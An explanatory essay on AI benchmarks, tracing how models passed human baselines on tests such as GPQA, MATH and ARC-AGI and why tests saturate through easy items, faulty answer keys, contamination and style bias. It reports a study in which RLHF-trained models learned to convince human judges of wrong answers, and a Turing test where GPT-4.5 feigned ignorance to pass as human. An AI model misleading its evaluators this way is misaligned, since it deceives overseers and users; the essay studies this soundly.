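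The essay score is the least reliable part of the result. Martínez repeated the original multiple-choice test and got almost the same accuracy, 75.6% against 75.7%. But lawyers who co-wrote Katz's paper graded GPT-4's essays. They compared the essays with good answers from Maryland, without the official scoring guide or the training that bar examiners receive.

Some critics also suspect that the exam questions were in GPT-4's training data. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, assumes that the data included past bar questions with their answers, and reports finding no statement that anyone checked. This seems too strong, since OpenAI says it scored GPT-4 on every exam with and without the questions found in the training data, and reported the lower score. Such a check can still miss reworded copies.

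Even after Martínez's corrections, GPT-4 scored much higher than GPT-3.5. Among first-time candidates, GPT-3.5 was at about the 2nd percentile and GPT-4 at the 62nd. GPT-4 passed the exam and beat the average first-time candidate, although it wrote worse essays than most people who passed.

### GPQA, a test for people with doctorates

GPQA, the "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark", appeared in 2023 and has multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. "Google-Proof" means that a web search is not supposed to be enough to answer them.

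The test's makers tried each question on two groups of people. First, specialists in the same field as the question's writer answered it, to see whether experts agreed on the answer. Then people who had or were working towards doctorates in other fields tried it. They had an incentive to get the answer right and could search the web freely. According to Steel.dev, which keeps a public table of benchmark results, they could spend more than 30 minutes on a question and still scored only 34%. The specialists scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later identified.

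Most AI companies report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that specialists tended to get right and most people from other fields got wrong. Specialists scored 81.2% on this subset, compared with 21.9% for people from other fields.

Both figures partly reflect how the makers chose the subset. The people from other fields scored below the chance level of 25% because the makers had kept the questions that these people got wrong. This selection probably also raised the specialists' score. Specialists with doctorates whom OpenAI later recruited scored 69.7% on the same 198 questions. This is probably the fairer baseline, because nobody had chosen the questions based on these specialists' answers.

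The best version of GPT-4 scored 39% on the full test at launch, 5 points above people from other fields and 26 points below specialists. On the Diamond subset, people from other fields scored 21.9%, which is worse than random guessing, so beating that score alone is not evidence of a model's ability.

Over the next year, chatbots seemed to make little progress in science. Andrew White, a chemist at the research organisation FutureHouse, told Nature that this had disappointed observers until OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, according to an extract in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

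OpenAI had trained o1 with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This taught o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, correct its own mistakes and try another approach when one failed. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy rose both with more training and with more time to reason about each question.

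On GPQA Diamond, o1 scored 77.3% and an early version, o1-preview, scored 73.3%, both higher than the specialists OpenAI tested. The gains over GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, varied greatly by subject.

| Subject | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 92.8% |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% |
| Biology | 61.6% | 69.2% |
| All questions | 50.6% | 77.3% |

o1's gains over GPT-4o on GPQA suggest that the test measures reasoning as well as recall, in different proportions for each subject. The largest gain came in physics, where many problems need several steps of calculation, and the smallest came in biology. *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* describes the test as a measure of how well a model finds information that search engines cannot. Some questions could fit that description, since a question can defeat a web search because the fact is obscure, even if it needs little reasoning.

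We also can't tell from the specialists' overall score whether o1 beat chemists at chemistry, where it scored only 64.7%. OpenAI warned that the result did not mean o1 was more capable than a person with a doctorate "in all respects".

Models passed the original specialists' score of 81.2% in the first half of 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.4%. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Epoch AI's own run of the test gave the model 84.8%. The test has only 198 questions, so the 95% margin of error on such a score is about 5 points either way, and the lead in Epoch AI's run could have been luck. Later models scored around 95%, too far above the specialists for luck to explain.

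### MATH, from a doctoral student to a gold medallist

In June 2022, Minerva had passed the doctoral student's 40% on MATH, the set of competition problems, but only by generating many solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer. By September 2024, GPT-4o scored 60.3% with a single answer to each problem.

In the same month, o1 scored 94.8%, also with a single answer, and passed the gold medallist's 90%. This was a little over two years after a model passed the first human score.

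A mathematician can lose points on MATH through arithmetic slips, so a medallist's score of 90% may reflect care more than the limits of their ability. Exceeding that score does not show that o1 could match a medallist at an actual olympiad.

OpenAI wrote that the best models did so well on MATH that the test no longer separated them, so it used the AIME instead, a 15-question exam that strong American school students take to qualify for the national olympiad. On the 2024 exams, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%.

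OpenAI's announcement opened by claiming that o1 ranked among the top 500 students in the country on this exam. That rank corresponds to a score of 13.9 out of 15, which o1 reached only when it produced 1,000 answers to each problem and a separate scoring program picked the best. With one answer per problem, it scored 11.1. Students submit one set of answers, so the lower score is the better comparison.

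### ARC-AGI-1 and the price of a crossing

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for machines, whereas GPQA and MATH are hard for most people. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Knowing many facts helps little, because the rule changes from puzzle to puzzle.

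Individual crowd workers scored 77%. In December 2024, ARC Prize, which runs the test, announced two scores for a preview of OpenAI's o3. The model got 75.7% within the organisers' spending limit, just below the crowd workers. With about 172 times as much computation, it got 87.5%, halfway between the individual workers and the human panel's 98%.

ARC Prize first estimated that the cheaper run cost roughly $20 per puzzle. At that rate the other run would have cost about $3,400 per puzzle, and ARC Prize later raised its estimates about tenfold. So whether o3 had passed the average person depended on how much OpenAI was willing to spend on each answer. A model could reach this level, but few people would have used it for such a task at that price.

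| Human baseline | Score | Model that passed it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, doctoral student in computer science | 40% | Minerva, with voting | June 2022 |
| GPQA, full set, skilled people from other fields | 34% | GPT-4 | 2023, when the test appeared |
| GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's specialists | 69.7% | o1-preview and o1 | September 2024 |
| MATH, olympiad gold medallist | 90% | o1 | September 2024 |
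| ARC-AGI-1, individual crowd workers | 77% | o3 preview, at high cost | December 2024 |
| GPQA Diamond, original specialists | 81.2% | o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | First half of 2025 |

### Does AI beat people "at basic tasks"?

In April 2024, the journal Nature ran a headline saying that AI now beats humans at basic tasks. According to the article, which drew on Stanford University's 2024 AI Index, AI systems nearly matched or exceeded people in reading comprehension, image classification and competition-level mathematics.

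The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* (2024) that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is different from beating them at the ability itself. Designers who call a test "reading comprehension" are only stating what they hope it measures.

She gives four reasons why a high score can mislead:

- The questions and answers may have been in the model's training data.
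- The model may have trained on very similar questions and may be reusing their patterns.
- The model may use shortcuts. One program that identified skin cancers in photographs relied partly on whether the picture contained a ruler, since photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one.
- A test score may not predict how a model does in the real world, even if the same score would predict this for a person.

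Mollick (2024), in *Superhuman?*, agrees that every benchmark has flaws but replies that very different measures rank the models in much the same order. He compared ten models' MMLU scores with their ratings on a site where users see two models' answers and vote for the better one, and found a correlation of 0.89. If the MMLU scores came mostly from memorised answers, we would not expect them to match users' votes so closely. But the votes compare models only with each other, so they can't show that any model is better than a person.

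Models later answered this objection more directly by passing people again on newly written questions, which could not have been in the training data. In 2023, the evidence for this was weak. GPT-4 reached the 99th percentile on a biology olympiad paper from 2020, but came below the 5th percentile on recent programming contests and between the 6th and 12th on the AMC 10 paper from 2022. We would expect these results from a model that depended on familiar material. But the contests also needed longer reasoning than most of the exams, so the age of the questions may not explain the whole difference.

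The evidence from 2024 is better. On simulated Codeforces contests, o1 beat 89% of human competitors, while GPT-4o beat only 11%. OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in that year's International Olympiad in Informatics. With the same ten hours and the same limit of 50 submissions per problem as the contestants, it placed at the 49th percentile, which is about average among some of the best young programmers in the world.

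As with the AIME, the score depended on how many attempts the model could make. It scored 213 points by choosing carefully which of its many programs to submit, and would have averaged 156 by choosing at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, more than any human contestant gets, it scored 362, above the gold medal mark.

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, experimental language models solved five of the six new problems. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reports that the official judges graded the models' solutions by the same criteria as the contestants'. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* urges caution about how much this showed. The five problems were all much easier than the hardest problem AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, had solved the year before. The sixth was much harder, and the language models failed to solve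 it.

These contests answer Mitchell's first objection well, because a model can't memorise the solution to a problem that nobody has published. They also make shortcuts less likely, at least in mathematics, where judges read a whole proof instead of checking a multiple-choice answer. They are weaker evidence against her point about similar questions, because Olympiads have decades of past papers and methods that solved old problems may also solve new ones. Human contestants train on past papers too, so this only partly weakens the comparison.

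The contest results have no bearing on her last objection, and they are weak evidence of how well models do basic tasks. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, still regularly got one grade-school maths question wrong, though the question is something of a trick and people get it wrong too. Some models also advised walking to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned. When Epoch AI's staff laid out the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked in which step of the manual each part first appeared, the best models got about 40% right. The staff had no proper human baseline, but their own trials suggested that a person could do the task in well under half an hour.

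Epoch AI thinks these verbal slips are getting harder to find and probably matter little in practice, because a model working on a longer task would often catch its own mistake, and it may be right. But the evidence that models beat people was stronger for olympiad problems than for some tasks most people find easy, so Nature's headline claimed too much about the tasks it named.

### Where these tests stand in late 2026

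Vals AI, a company that tests models, no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new releases. In Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, the top three scores on 1 September 2026 were 95.45% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 95.20% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 94.70% for xAI's Grok 4.6. Each question is worth about half a point, so about half a question separates first place from second. LLM Reference's *GPQA* lists 96.4% for Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon. All four scores are at least 13 points above that of the original specialists and 25 above that of the specialists OpenAI recruited.

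By 2024, MATH could no longer distinguish between the best models, and ARC Prize has followed ARC-AGI-1 with two harder tests, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Epoch AI still includes GPQA Diamond, ARC-AGI-1 and the hardest level of MATH in its combined capability score, according to its *Included benchmarks*. The score covers 264 models, and these tests can still distinguish between many of the older and weaker ones.

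## Why a test stops showing improvement once models pass people

The leading models of 2026 may still differ in scientific ability, but GPQA Diamond can no longer measure the difference. This happens to a test when its questions become too easy, mistakes in the answer key limit the score, models have already seen the questions, or human judges can't tell which answer is better.

### Easy questions carry little information

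If every model gets a question right, the question can't tell us which model is best. An *item response model*, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the scores alone, puts a number on how much a question tells us. In the simplest version, a test-taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − θ)).

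Rearranging gives ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = θ − *b*. The left-hand side is the score in *logits*. If a model's ability rises by some amount, its score in logits rises by that amount on every question, easy or hard.

How much we learn from a question depends on how quickly *p* changes with ability and how much luck affects a single answer. In this model, the rate of change and the variance of the answer both equal *p*(1 − *p*). The *information* in a question is the square of the rate divided by the variance, which is also *p*(1 − *p*).

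| Chance of a correct answer | Information per question | Questions needed to match 100 questions at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 156 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 526 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 2,525 |

Take a test with 198 questions, the length of GPQA Diamond. A rise from 93% to 95% and a rise from 50% to 59% are the same gain in ability:

ln(0.95/0.05) − ln(0.93/0.07) = 2.944 − 2.587 ≈ 0.36 logits

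ln(0.59/0.41) − ln(0.50/0.50) = 0.364 − 0 ≈ 0.36 logits.

To see whether luck could explain such a gain, we compare it with the standard error of the difference between the two scores:

√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/198 + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/198 ).

The rise from 93% to 95% has a standard error of 2.4 points, so the 2-point gain is only 0.8 standard errors. The rise from 50% to 59% has a standard error of 5.0 points, so the 9-point gain is 1.8 standard errors. Researchers usually require a difference of about 2 standard errors before they call it real. To reach that level, the test would need about 1,080 questions for the first gain and about 230 for the second.

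These figures are approximate because they treat all questions as equally difficult and ignore lucky guesses. Comparing two models question by question can also remove some of the noise, since both answer the same questions.

The formula also explains why so many early tests stopped being useful soon after models passed people. People scored between 87 and 91 on GLUE, SuperGLUE and SQuAD 1.1, so a model that outscored them had little room left to improve. On MMLU, the crowd workers scored so low that the test remained useful for comparing models for years after GPT-3 passed them.

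A test can still show improvement after models pass people, unless the human score is close to the maximum. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) leaves human scores out of its definition of saturation because models that have all passed the human baseline may still be easy to tell apart.

### Wrong answer keys

MMLU has more than 14,000 test questions, so luck has little effect on its scores. Its main limit is the answer key. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, rechecked 5,700 questions by hand and estimated that 6.49% of the whole test contains errors. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. The errors include wrong answers in the key, unclear questions, and questions with several correct options or none.

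A test-taker who knew every answer would score about 93.5% if they never matched the answer key where it was wrong. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, so later models could gain only about 7 points.

As a model's score nears the limit, errors in the answer key account for more of its remaining mistakes. If a model scores 92% and misses every faulty question, those questions make up about four-fifths of its mistakes, and the score is a poor measure of what the model still doesn't know. Tests written by specialists can have this problem too. Epoch AI has had to correct FrontierMath, a set of problems by professional mathematicians.

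Programming tests can also reject correct work, even though they have no answer key in the usual sense. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of a problem and changes the code to fix it. The changed code must then pass all of the hidden tests, which check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works.

Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a task. The 500 tasks that were kept became SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies then widely used to report progress in programming.

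A second review found that many unfair tasks had survived. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines the 138 tasks that its model o3 could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4% turned out to have serious faults:

- In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned.
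- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had repaired three.
- The other 5.1% had various problems.

OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks number about 82 of the 500. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best model had reached 80.9%, so most of the remaining 19.1 points may have been unattainable.

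OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of the 731 to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

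If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound ones would score at most 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. This is possible because some faults make tasks easier to pass. The engineers found that 9.4% of all the tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. The total score doesn't show whether weak tests raise it more than strict tests lower it.

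OpenAI has an interest in these results, since its own models are scored on both benchmarks. But it describes specific faults that other programmers can check, and it also rejected the test it had just recommended.

### Contamination and tuning to the test

*Contamination* means that questions or answers from a test were in a model's training data. SWE-bench is especially prone to this because its problems and solutions come from public code that many companies use for training.

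OpenAI first suspected contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that this setting was added in a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task test, slightly more than the 6 points by which the best score had risen in the previous six months.

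OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task over as many as 15 turns of conversation. Each model could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview could write out a task's description and solution when given only its identification number.

This is strong evidence that the three models had trained on some of the material. It doesn't show how much that raised their scores, because a model may have memorized a solution it could also have worked out. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, but gives no figure for the effect on the total score.

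The problem extends beyond programming. Akhtar and colleagues cite a review that found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark items. In another study they cite, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude filled in missing parts of test questions far more accurately than they should have been able to.

Developers can also raise a score without leaking any questions, by testing several versions of a model and choosing the one that scores highest. Suppose a company trains ten equally good versions, each of which would get 90% on an endless supply of similar questions. On a test with 198 questions, luck typically moves each score by about 2.1 points. If luck affects each version independently, the highest of the ten scores will be about 3.3 points too high on average. The effect is smaller in practice because versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes. But companies make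 many such choices, about training data, instructions and settings, and may check the same few benchmarks each time.

Easy questions and faulty answer keys hide real improvement, but contamination and tuning can raise scores without real improvement. A contaminated test may therefore seem to work for a long time, because its scores keep rising and differ clearly between models.

A new test can reveal contamination. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, studied 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used in their announcements. They found that scores often dropped when a company moved to a newer, harder test of the same skill. Contamination may have raised the old scores, but, as Deveci and Ataman acknowledge, a harder test would lower scores anyway. The best comparison would use new questions as difficult as the old ones, like the new SQuAD questions on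 which models lost up to 17 points while people lost almost none.

### When raters can't tell which answer is better

Some tests have no answer key. On the voting site where users compare two models' answers, the quality of the results depends on which flaws those users can notice. Most people can tell when an answer is rude, confused or off topic, but far fewer can spot a wrong step in a proof or a drug dose that is slightly too high.

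Votes then depend more on style. Suppose model A gives a better answer than model B, and users can see the difference in one comparison out of ten. They choose A every time in those cases. In the other nine they go by appearance, and slightly prefer B, so A wins only 45% of them. A's share of all votes is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 50.5%.

The users would rate the two models as practically equal, although A is better.

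Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), who worked on the voting site, measured the effect of style in *Does Style Matter?* They added each answer's length and use of headings, lists and bold type to the statistical model that turns votes into ratings. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The adjustment is imperfect because a longer answer may also be a better one, but it shows that part of the original ranking reflected presentation.

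Training can make the problem worse. Companies often train models to give the kinds of answers people say they prefer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects the people who judge the answers. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or solved a programming problem.

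After the training, the models persuaded people more often but were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points on the passages and 18.3 on the programming problems. The judges would probably have done better with more time, but people who vote on chatbots seldom spend even ten minutes on an answer, so judging was, if anything, easier in the experiment than it is for those voters.

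Crowd workers, whose scores were the standard to beat in 2018, are therefore poorly suited to grading the best models on hard tasks. Specialists can replace them, and OpenAI has trained reviewers with relevant experience for some of its tests, though it admits that this takes a lot of resources. Other organisations use models as judges. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, uses a rotating panel of leading models to grade one of its tests of office work. Using models is cheaper, but they may share the weaknesses of the models they grade.

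On some tasks, even experts would disagree about the right output. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a *reliability ceiling* as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can remove. The ceiling is 1 for arithmetic because the question determines the answer. It is lower for a poem because much depends on the reader's taste, so no model can please everyone.

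His survey of benchmarks fits this idea. On the mathematics tests where the leading models had similar scores, those scores were nearly perfect. On most writing tests, the leading models also had similar scores, but well below the maximum. This could mean that the models had done as well as readers' differing tastes allow, or that they all had the same faults, which a later model might correct.

### How many tests are saturated?

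Majumdar took his measure of bunching from Akhtar and colleagues, who applied it to 60 text-based benchmarks. They compare the best model's score, *s*₁, with the fifth-best, *s*₅. First they divide the gap by its standard error:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √( (*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n* ),

where *n* is the number of questions. The *saturation index* is then exp(−*R*²). It is 1 if the five models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. The researchers call a benchmark highly saturated if the index is at least 0.7.

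MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from the MATH test, makes a good example. The best score in their data was 99.2%, from o3, and the fifth-best was 98.2%, from Claude Opus 4. The square root of 500 is 22.4, so the standard error is

√( (0.992 × 0.008 + 0.982 × 0.018) / 22.4 ) ≈ 0.034.

*R* is then 0.010 / 0.034 ≈ 0.30, and the index is exp(−0.30²) ≈ 0.92.

Unusually, the formula divides by the square root of *n*, while the usual standard error divides by *n*, so it treats this test as if it had 22 questions instead of 500. The researchers did this because a few benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions and would otherwise hardly ever count as saturated. The choice greatly affects the result, since with all 500 questions *R* would be 1.4 and the index 0.14, which counts as low saturation.

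By their measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9. When the researchers used *n* itself, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The study is therefore more reliable on which benchmarks are the most saturated than on how many are saturated.

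A test can have a high index while the top models still score well below the maximum, which Akhtar and colleagues call *stagnation*. On LiveBench, whose makers keep adding new questions, the top five models were within 1.1 points of each other at about 79%, which gives an index of 0.99. A new training method could separate them again. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, had an index of only 0.22, with 11.4 points between first and fifth place.

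The study also tested several common ideas about how to make a benchmark last.

| Idea | What Akhtar and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Have experts write or select the questions | Less saturation than in other tests of similar age |
| Keep the test questions secret | No clear difference |
| Ask for written answers instead of multiple choice | No clear difference |
| Use several languages | Less saturation, but these tests were 16 months younger on average |
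| Use more questions | Less saturation |

It makes sense that expert-written questions help, since experts can write questions that stay difficult for longer. The evidence is only moderately strong, because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average and the effect of age is hard to remove completely.

The result on secret questions is weaker because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks kept their questions private. If two of the four were saturated, the true saturation rate for such tests could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Secrecy protects against contamination, but it can't stop questions from becoming too easy, so there is no reason to expect it to keep a test useful forever.

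The advantage of longer tests is partly built into the index. Since *n* appears in the formula, a longer test gets a lower index even if the models' scores are identical. Longer tests do measure small differences better, but the study isn't independent evidence of this.

A benchmark's age had less effect on saturation than one might expect. Among benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. Many of the newer benchmarks had therefore lost much of their value within two years.

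Deveci and Ataman found a stronger link with age using a simpler definition, a score of at least 80%. By August 2025, a model from at least one of the three companies had reached that score on 27 of the 52 benchmarks. Of the remaining 25 benchmarks, 15 dated from 2025 and 8 from 2024. But companies choose which tests to report, and tend to drop those on which their models already do well. The new tests they report are therefore likely to be hard, which exaggerates the link.

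### What one index dropped and what it kept

Few tests still separate the best models, as changes to one widely used ranking show. Version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, dropped MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), the 2025 AIME mathematics exam and the programming test LiveCodeBench. AI companies had long cited all three in their marketing, according to VentureBeat.

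In June 2026, Artificial Analysis removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, because it no longer separated the leading models well enough. It removed GPQA Diamond on 4 September, describing the test as saturated, and gave more weight to tests with secret questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

By late October, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed 14 tests as "legacy". They included MATH-500, the scientific programming test SciCode, the original Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and the three tests that version 4.0 had dropped. Some, such as Terminal-Bench 2.1, were there because newer versions had replaced them, not because they were saturated.

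The index in June used nine tests. By late October only one of them, AA-Omniscience, was still there in roughly the same form. Version 5.0 also had nine tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | Tasks | Weight | Secret questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Complete long business projects | 91 | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Automate work in business software | 657 | 5% | Yes |
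| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long documents | 100 | 5% | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change the code of open-source projects | 132 | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do tasks by typing computer commands | 66 | 10% | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Do scientific tasks by typing commands | 70 | 15% | No |
| CritPt v2, hard part | Solve difficult science problems | 40 | 10% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions without making things up | 3,000 | 15% | Yes |
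| HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard academic questions | 1,000 | 10% | No |

Tests with secret questions carry 60% of the weight, and tests where the model uses tools such as a command line carry 70%. School and university exams, which made up most of the comparisons in 2023, are no longer included. Hardly any of the tasks would suit the crowd workers who provided the human scores for GLUE.

Most of the new tests are short because long tasks are expensive to write and run. A short test can still give more information than a longer, easier one. If models solve half of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, the total information is 66 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 16.5. If they answer 95% of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond correctly, it is 198 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.4. But short tests are noisy. With 66 tasks and a score of 50%, the 95% margin of error from the choice of tasks is about 12 points either way.

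Replacing tests also makes it hard to follow progress over time. The Decoder, a news site covering AI, reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 came out. Later in 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 63 in August, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but had only 51 on the Artificial Analysis list for version 4.3 in September because the tests were harder. Joining these scores into one line would wrongly suggest that AI had become worse. The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to avoid this by estimating how difficult each test is.

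Averaging many tests can also make a small lead look more solid than it is. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* analyzed ten sets of public rankings. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, the leader's advantage was too small to matter, was inconsistent across tasks, or vanished when the researchers left out some of the data. Often a few unusual tasks produced most of the lead.

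### A loss of signal is different from a loss of progress

AI can still be improving when test scores level off. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose only 6 points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. If every task were fair, that would be a gain of 0.35 logits. If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the share of fair tasks solved would have risen from 89.6% to 96.8%, a gain of about 1.25 logits. The same 6 points could therefore reflect a small gain in ability or one more than three times as large. Some of those points may also reflect contamination, meaning that models remembered solutions.

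A plateau is better evidence of slower progress if it also appears on sound tests where models still have plenty of room to improve. But even these tests can fail to show progress if they are so hard that every model scores close to zero, because *p*(1 − *p*) is as small at 2% as at 98%.

Sometimes a saturated test means models have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues point out that this is a good outcome if the test measures what it is supposed to measure. A model that can already correct the spelling in any ordinary letter cannot improve at that task, so a flat score would be accurate.

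This bears on why people disagree about how fast AI is improving. Garrison Lovely argued in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Time, 2025) that recent gains had come mostly in technical fields such as advanced science and programming, where most people can't easily notice them. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails may see little change from one model to the next, and may be right that it has stopped getting better at emails. But that is weak evidence about whether it has improved at proving theorems, which they have no reason to ask for and couldn't check.

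## 2024 to 2026: persuasion, conversation, creativity and forecasting

Some abilities are hard to test with an answer key. There is no single right way to change someone's mind, and a question about next month's oil price has no answer yet. Researchers test these abilities by giving people and models the same tasks and comparing the results.

### The average and the best

"Better than people" can mean better than the average person or better than the best one. If scores follow a bell curve, a model that is one standard deviation above the average beats 84% of people. In a city of 100,000 adults, 16,000 would still do better. The best person is much further from the average, and the distance grows with the number of people:

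| Size of group | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 |

How long a model takes to get from average human performance to the best also depends on how much people differ in skill. Chess programs took decades to get from beginner to champion because human skill at chess varies so widely. If people are all about equally good at something, a small improvement can take a model past everyone.

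### Creativity: above most people, below the best

The Divergent Association Task is a short creativity test that asks for ten words as different from each other as possible. The rules in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) allow only single English nouns, with no names or technical terms. A program estimates how far apart the words are in meaning. For example, "cat" is further from "thimble" than from "dog". The score is the average distance between the words.

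*Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) found that GPT-3.5 scored above the human average on a test of creativity, and GPT-4 scored higher than 96% of people. If human scores follow a bell curve, GPT-4 was about 1.75 standard deviations above the average. These scores are from 2023, so they are a poor guide to current models.

Other comparisons have had mixed results on whether people or models are more creative. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) lists experiments in which people did better on tests of this kind and others in which models did, and suggests that differences in method explain the conflict. Its own experiment separates more creative people from less creative ones.

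A high score on the word task may also be weak evidence of creativity. A program that picked ten nouns at random from a dictionary would probably name unrelated things. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) uses such a program as a comparison, along with one designed to exploit the scoring. It cites research in psychology suggesting that the task mainly measures novelty. A creative idea usually also has to be useful or fitting, which the task doesn't require of the words.

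### Conversation: the Turing test

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of whether people can tell a machine from a person in a typed conversation. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 online workers. In each round, an *interrogator* chatted for up to five minutes with two *witnesses* at once, a fellow participant and a program, and then decided which was human. A program that nobody could tell from a person would be judged human 50% of the time.

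They analysed 1,023 games.

| Program | Instructions | All games | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | With persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1, a Meta model | With persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 | Basic | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | None | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 21% | 17% | 25% |

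The basic instructions were to convince the interrogator that the model was human, and they included the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona version also had the model play a slightly nerdy 19-year-old who likes video games, leaves out full stops and mostly replies in fewer than five words. Adding the persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Jones and Bergen had chosen it after trying five sets of instructions on seven models, but they then tested it on two new groups of people, so a lucky choice of persona can't explain the result.

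The persona prompt also told the model that it didn't know much about the world and shouldn't pretend to. Hiding its abilities this way probably helped GPT-4.5 pass, because interrogators who judged a witness human for not knowing something were right more often than most. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

A perfect imitation of a person would win only half the time, so GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% means that interrogators had mistaken ideas about how a program would talk, not that GPT-4.5 is more human than people. Some chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

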